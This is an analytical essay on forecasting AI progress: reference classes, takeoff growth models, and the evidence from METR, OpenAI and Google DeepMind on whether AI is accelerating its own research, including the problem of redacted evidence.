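In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) adds a condition to the framework, which he defends "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even then, he doesn't think any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do. They are starting a research nonprofit to study these limits and the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

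The condition matters because the AI Futures Project is forecasting that kind of discontinuity. Electricity is a poor guide to whether the discontinuity will happen, since electric motors didn't design better motors. It is much more useful as a guide to what would follow. Someone could expect an automated coder in 2028 and large effects on most jobs in the 2040s without contradiction.

The evidence so far doesn't settle how fast those effects will come. Normal growth and employment in 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but most forecasters with much shorter timelines also expected them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their argument, points out that AI's impacts can arrive gradually at first even if AI isn't continuous with earlier technologies.

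### The dispute over the "outside view"

These comparisons lead to opposite expectations, and a forecaster can usually find one that supports an opinion they already hold. Hanson's transitions suggest a sudden acceleration, while electricity suggests decades of adjustment. Even past AI forecasts can be a reason to move today's dates later or earlier, since the early forecasts tended to be too soon and the recent ones too late. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people with contradictory worldviews can each find their own obviously true, and forecasters can feel the same way about their choice of reference class.

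Forecasters often defend such comparisons by calling them "the outside view". In 2019 Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more. Two years later he thought the term was doing more harm than good and proposed dropping it. The term originally meant reference-class forecasting, but he had since heard people use it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias by a guessed amount, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. People had described Bio Anchors both as an outside view and as its opposite, an inside view.

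Kokotajlo did not object to most of these methods, but he complained that the experiments on reference classes made all of them look well supported. Someone who says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a data set or may just find the idea strange. One critic replied that people usually make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would fix most of the problem. Kokotajlo's solution of naming the method seems better for published forecasts, because readers can then check the evidence for that method.

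Yudkowsky suggested a test for telling a reference class from a loose analogy. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the comparison is only an analogy. Kahneman's curriculum project passes because, like the past cases, it was a team writing a curriculum. AGI probably fails the test for every reference class discussed here.

Even a reference class that seems to match exactly can fail this test. The panellists who forecast AI's success on the Millennium Prize problems used mathematicians' past success rate on those same problems, which is data about human solvers rather than AI.

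In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value because AGI is unprecedented. They add that if AI progress stalled for a long time, research on earlier technologies would become more relevant than methods designed for AGI. So a forecaster needs some view of where AI is heading before choosing past cases.

### What would a disciplined procedure look like?

Past cases are most useful for the parts of a forecast that have many precedents. Companies have built many power plants and chip factories, and employers have adopted many kinds of software. A forecaster could use this history to estimate how quickly computing power can grow or how soon offices will use a new AI system, without needing a past case that resembles AGI as a whole.

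For each part, forecasters could adapt Green and Armstrong's procedure to make it harder to choose cases that give a preferred answer:

- The administrator defines one measurable outcome, such as the number of years between a technology's first sale and its use by half of all firms.
- Historians, economists and engineers who disagree about AI list cases separately, including technologies that failed.
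- They rate similarity using descriptions that leave out how each case ended, as far as possible.
- The administrator fixes the rule for combining the cases in advance and publishes the full spread of outcomes, not just the average.
- The same group first tries the procedure on an older technology. For example, they could forecast the spread of the internet using only cases from before 1990.
- Anyone who then adjusts the result for recent evidence about AI reports the size of the adjustment and the reason for it.

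None of the best-known AI timelines comes from a procedure like this. Davidson's report comes closest, since it names its reference classes, turns each one into a number and includes a tool that lets readers enter their own. But Davidson chose the classes and judged their relevance himself, and his reviewers suggested others. A panel could have shown how much the forecast depended on his choices. A panel need not be expensive, since Green and Armstrong collected their 97 structured forecasts by emailing experts a questionnaire and descriptions of no more than two pages.

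## How well supported are forecasts of a rapid takeoff?

AI now seems to be speeding up AI research at Anthropic, perhaps by a lot. This makes a rapid takeoff more likely, but it doesn't establish that progress would keep accelerating once AI did most of the research. The most dramatic takeoff forecasts depend on that continued acceleration, and nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine whether it would happen.

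### How AI could speed up its own development

Takeoff forecasts describe a feedback loop. AI does part of AI research, so researchers find better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms produce better AI, which can do more of the research.

A simple growth model gives the condition for this loop to speed up without more hardware. Let E be the total research effort so far and S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed number of chips can do. In suitable units, suppose that:

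S = Eʳ

Each doubling of total research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research gets 2ʳ times faster with each doubling of effort. The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes 2/2ʳ times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which means that each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

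The table works through one case on each side, assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of total research effort | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 6.0 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 22.4 months |
| Total time | 31 months | 67 months |
| Gain in software efficiency | 64-fold | 7-fold |

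If r stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so the model has to fail at some point. Presumably r falls as algorithms approach physical limits.

Progress could be fast at first even if r is below 1, because that threshold only determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over the research. If AI researchers were ten times as productive as the people they replaced, several years of progress could happen within months before the slowdown became noticeable.

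In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, both with wide ranges. These estimates fall on both sides of 1 and come from periods when people did the research.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's takeoff model puts the same loop into a simulation of the whole economy:

1. Companies spend money on chips and research, which increases effective compute.
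2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including research tasks.
3. People move to the tasks that AI can't do yet, so total research output rises, though the remaining human tasks hold it back.
4. More research leads to better algorithms and better chips, and AI's growing usefulness attracts more investment. Both increase effective compute again.

Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. He gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten.

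These dates depend heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to go from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess was about 10,000 times as much. Without any feedback, this would take about seven years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth he originally expected, or about four at the 10.7-fold growth Crox measured. If the 10,000-fold guess is right, a takeoff lasting a few years doesn't require much feedback. But the guess was largely a judgment, and if AI needed a million times as much, takeoff without feedback would take 50% longer.

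### The AI Futures Project's takeoff model

The AI Futures Project divides a researcher's job into writing the code for experiments and "research taste", which is deciding which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. In its model, coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each one.

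In this model, AI automates coding first and research taste later. Taste matters more for a takeoff because a company with unlimited programmers would soon run out of chips for its experiments, while better taste gets more out of the same chips. Lifland assumes that the best human researchers have about four times as much taste as the median researcher at an AI company. He raised this from 3.7 in August 2026 because of early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI models' research taste. Halstead reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 did about as well as human experts in those tests, though only on tasks with answers that can be checked.

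Until August, an algorithmic discovery in the forecasting model improved the simulated AI immediately, although a real company usually has to train a new AI model before it benefits. Lifland and colleagues explain that the forecasting model now simulates the leading company's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The omission was significant because the model's main purpose is to estimate how quickly improvements build on one another.

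The forecasters also adjust the model's takeoff speeds by judgment, in different directions. Halstead worries that the model might leave out other delays, so he assumes a 25% chance that going from an automated coder to AI that beats top human experts must take at least six months. Lifland makes takeoff faster because the model doesn't include AI speeding up the design and production of chips.

### Why takeoff might be slower

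Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI can't create more chips just by thinking faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour grows tenfold and research compute stays the same, progress gets only about 3.5 times faster. Doubling AI labour then speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55 instead of 2, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With r at 1.5, progress would slow down.

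This version may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, the condition would again be r above 1. But researchers also need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, and those experiments keep getting bigger.

The formula may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily one can replace the other. In one version of their analysis, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the newest models, labour could hardly replace computing power at all. The two versions led to opposite conclusions about a takeoff,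 so the existing data can't settle the question.

Some steps also have to happen one after another. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months. In the example where r is 1.5, the sixth doubling takes only 2.1 months, so a company that had to train a new model for each doubling couldn't keep up that pace. It could make some improvements more quickly by updating an existing model. Serial steps are therefore a good argument against a takeoff that lasts weeks, but a weaker one against a takeoff of a year or two.

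Finally, ideas get harder to find. The growth model already includes this, since r falls if each improvement needs more research than the last. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to keep getting more useful to researchers just to maintain the faster pace.

### Checking the models against the forecasting principles

The takeoff models follow the Golden Rule checklist's guideline on choosing variables from prior knowledge better than its other guidelines for causal models. Economists have long explained technological progress by the number of researchers, their equipment and the difficulty of finding new ideas. The main omissions are data, which Lifland thinks could slow progress, and deliberate slowdowns, which the AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume won't happen.

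The models' estimates of the size of the effects are much less well supported. Climate scientists could measure how much heat carbon dioxide traps without waiting for the planet to warm, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how much faster AI research goes when a company has more labour and the same number of chips. An AI company could run a useful experiment by randomly giving some research teams more computing power than others, but none has published such an experiment.

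The checklist recommends shrinking uncertain effects, which would mean assuming weaker feedback and therefore a slower takeoff. Several forecasters in effect did this for 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, that forecast was too low.

Takeoff models also have almost no past data to be tested against, because AI has never done most of the research. Forecasters can check whether a model reproduces past progress in algorithms, but models with many different assumptions about automation would pass that test. The AI Futures Model did badly on the first informative test, in November, when AI's contribution at Anthropic seemed to be much larger than Lifland and colleagues had expected. This result is evidence against that version of the model, but it doesn't validate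 a faster one.

### Is progress at Anthropic really twice as fast?

The best evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

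The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

- Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9.
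- Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of doing the analysis. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is more believable. The benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models have nearly solved many of them.

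In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. A jump is weaker evidence about future progress than a steeper slope. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same models, so the graph has fewer independent points than it seems to.

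Still, nearly all of these analyses find some acceleration. It is much less clear what caused it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Lifland and colleagues take METR's numbers to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The table uses the share as an exponent, which gives the same result (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), and shows results for other inputs.

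| Overall speed-up | AI's share | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 |

At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be 1.2, within the range that Greenblatt had expected.

Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula attributes only 55% of the faster software progress to labour, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company uses research compute to test ideas, not to train its final models. The result still matters for takeoff, because a company can move chips from other work to research for a while, but then needs to buy more.

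In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, the blogger Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may instead just come from the same improvement in training that OpenAI made earlier. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the suggestion some support. In April it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

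This explanation is simple, and it fits METR's view that AI wasn't the only cause of fast progress in late 2025. METR's attribution is about why progress is *still* fast a year later, and METR hasn't published its reasons. Scores over the next year should help show which explanation is right. If reasoning training explains most of the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the current 29 points a year, or slow down. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep increasing.

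### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than two to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
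2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and research compute doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is higher, maybe about 10 times.

In the third step, Cotra means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. That is a much larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, because adding people to a team creates delays and duplicated work.

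Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, and Cotra thinks this matches her estimate of 10 surprisingly well. But she calls her estimate very uncertain, and employees are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

The calculation can also be run in reverse, from researcher uplift to overall progress. If AI makes researchers u times as productive, overall progress is (1 + √u)/2 times as fast. This assumes that algorithms and training compute have contributed equally to progress, and it ignores the effect of easy ideas running out. The table applies the formula to four figures for uplift, treating each as if it covered all of a researcher's work.

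| Evidence | Uplift | Implied speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer study, low estimate | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| METR's developer study, high estimate | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports, autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

AI would barely affect the pace of progress if METR's measurements are right, but would more than double it if the latest staff reports are. Most of the disagreement about whether a takeoff has started is about which of these estimates is right.

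Neither kind of evidence is good enough to settle the question. METR (2026) published its developer study in February and thinks the results understate AI's benefit, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. METR also found it harder to time people who run several AI agents at once. We can't infer from the study how much Anthropic's staff gain from newer, unreleased models.

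In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of employees provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends a larger sample and more precise response options.

Anthropic's output data is only a little more informative. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implies a researcher uplift above 2.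 An uplift of 2 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

It is therefore reasonable to think that uplift at Anthropic is well above METR's measurements but below what staff report. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The later evidence makes a larger effect more likely.

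### OpenAI's pretraining record

If the loop is real, it should appear at other companies too. On 22 November, OpenAI published its base models' pretraining loss on unseen code from its own codebase. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Base models have only learned to predict text and have not yet had the later training that teaches them to reason and help users.

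Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The factor of seven exaggerates the acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for years, so almost any progress would look fast in comparison. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The recent rate of improvement is only about three times the average since GPT-3.5.

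The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was catching up (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. The company could then apply its backlog of ideas and spare computing power in quick succession. This explains the timing without assuming that AI helped, and it implies that the fast improvement will end when the backlog runs out. The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI used a small set of test data and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed how its models split text into pieces.

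Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, AI improved greatly at mathematics and programming, mostly through later training. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's loss suddenly started falling faster, but two broad indexes of AI ability show no matching change. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

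OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

### Google DeepMind's mixed signals

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

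This is what the growth model would predict if AI mostly helped with coding and people still decided what to research. It also suggests that a company can use AI for most of its code without getting close to a takeoff.

However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Something may have changed in the weeks after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term for ordinary help with coding. The October report deserves more weight because it included figures, although outsiders can't check those either.

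The difference between the companies may also be real. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, or its acceleration may have had another cause that Google DeepMind didn't share.

### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's assessment with several methods for dating a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
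| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple takeoff model | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it, so they are less varied than they look. If AI's true contribution is 1.2 instead of 1.7, several of the dates would all be later. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can sustain a takeoff, so its date isn't evidence that this will happen.

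On the other hand, most of the simple extrapolations leave out further speed-up from automation. If that feedback loop is strengthening, the dates they predict are too late. The 2027 forecast is therefore not an extreme reading of METR's estimate, though it depends on that estimate being roughly right.

The forecasters are less certain about what follows, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. But about a year of faster progress can't show that the acceleration is compounding, because a constant rate twice as high and a rate that keeps increasing would look much the same over that period, especially with so few models.

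### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. METR's table of what it had seen but couldn't describe covers estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

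Some of the evidence that matters most for a takeoff has been redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of bottlenecks isn't public, so someone who thinks a shortage of chips for experiments will slow research can't check whether METR had a good answer. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might well disagree with METR's conclusion.

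In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". This left out how close the company was to the threshold in its own safety policy, which counts a factor of two as a dramatic acceleration of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

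Anthropic has mixed incentives. It invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome signs that its progress is accelerating. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down during the same weeks. Evidence of rapid progress supports that call and also makes regulation more likely.

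METR has its own reasons to be careful, and acknowledges that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticises redactions. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed all of this, which makes the assessment more credible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the main question.

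Outsiders could find mistakes in the AI 2027 model because its code was public, but only people at Anthropic and METR could find similar ones in the redacted analysis.

Companies could disclose more without giving away their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published loss curves, which show how fast their models improved but not how the companies achieved this. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies track the automation of research in standardised formats they could share if coordination became necessary. Anthropic also gave METR its forecasts of how a future model would perform. It could publish those forecasts a few months after releasing the model, when they would be less useful to competitors. Outsiders could then check whether the company had predicted its own acceleration correctly.
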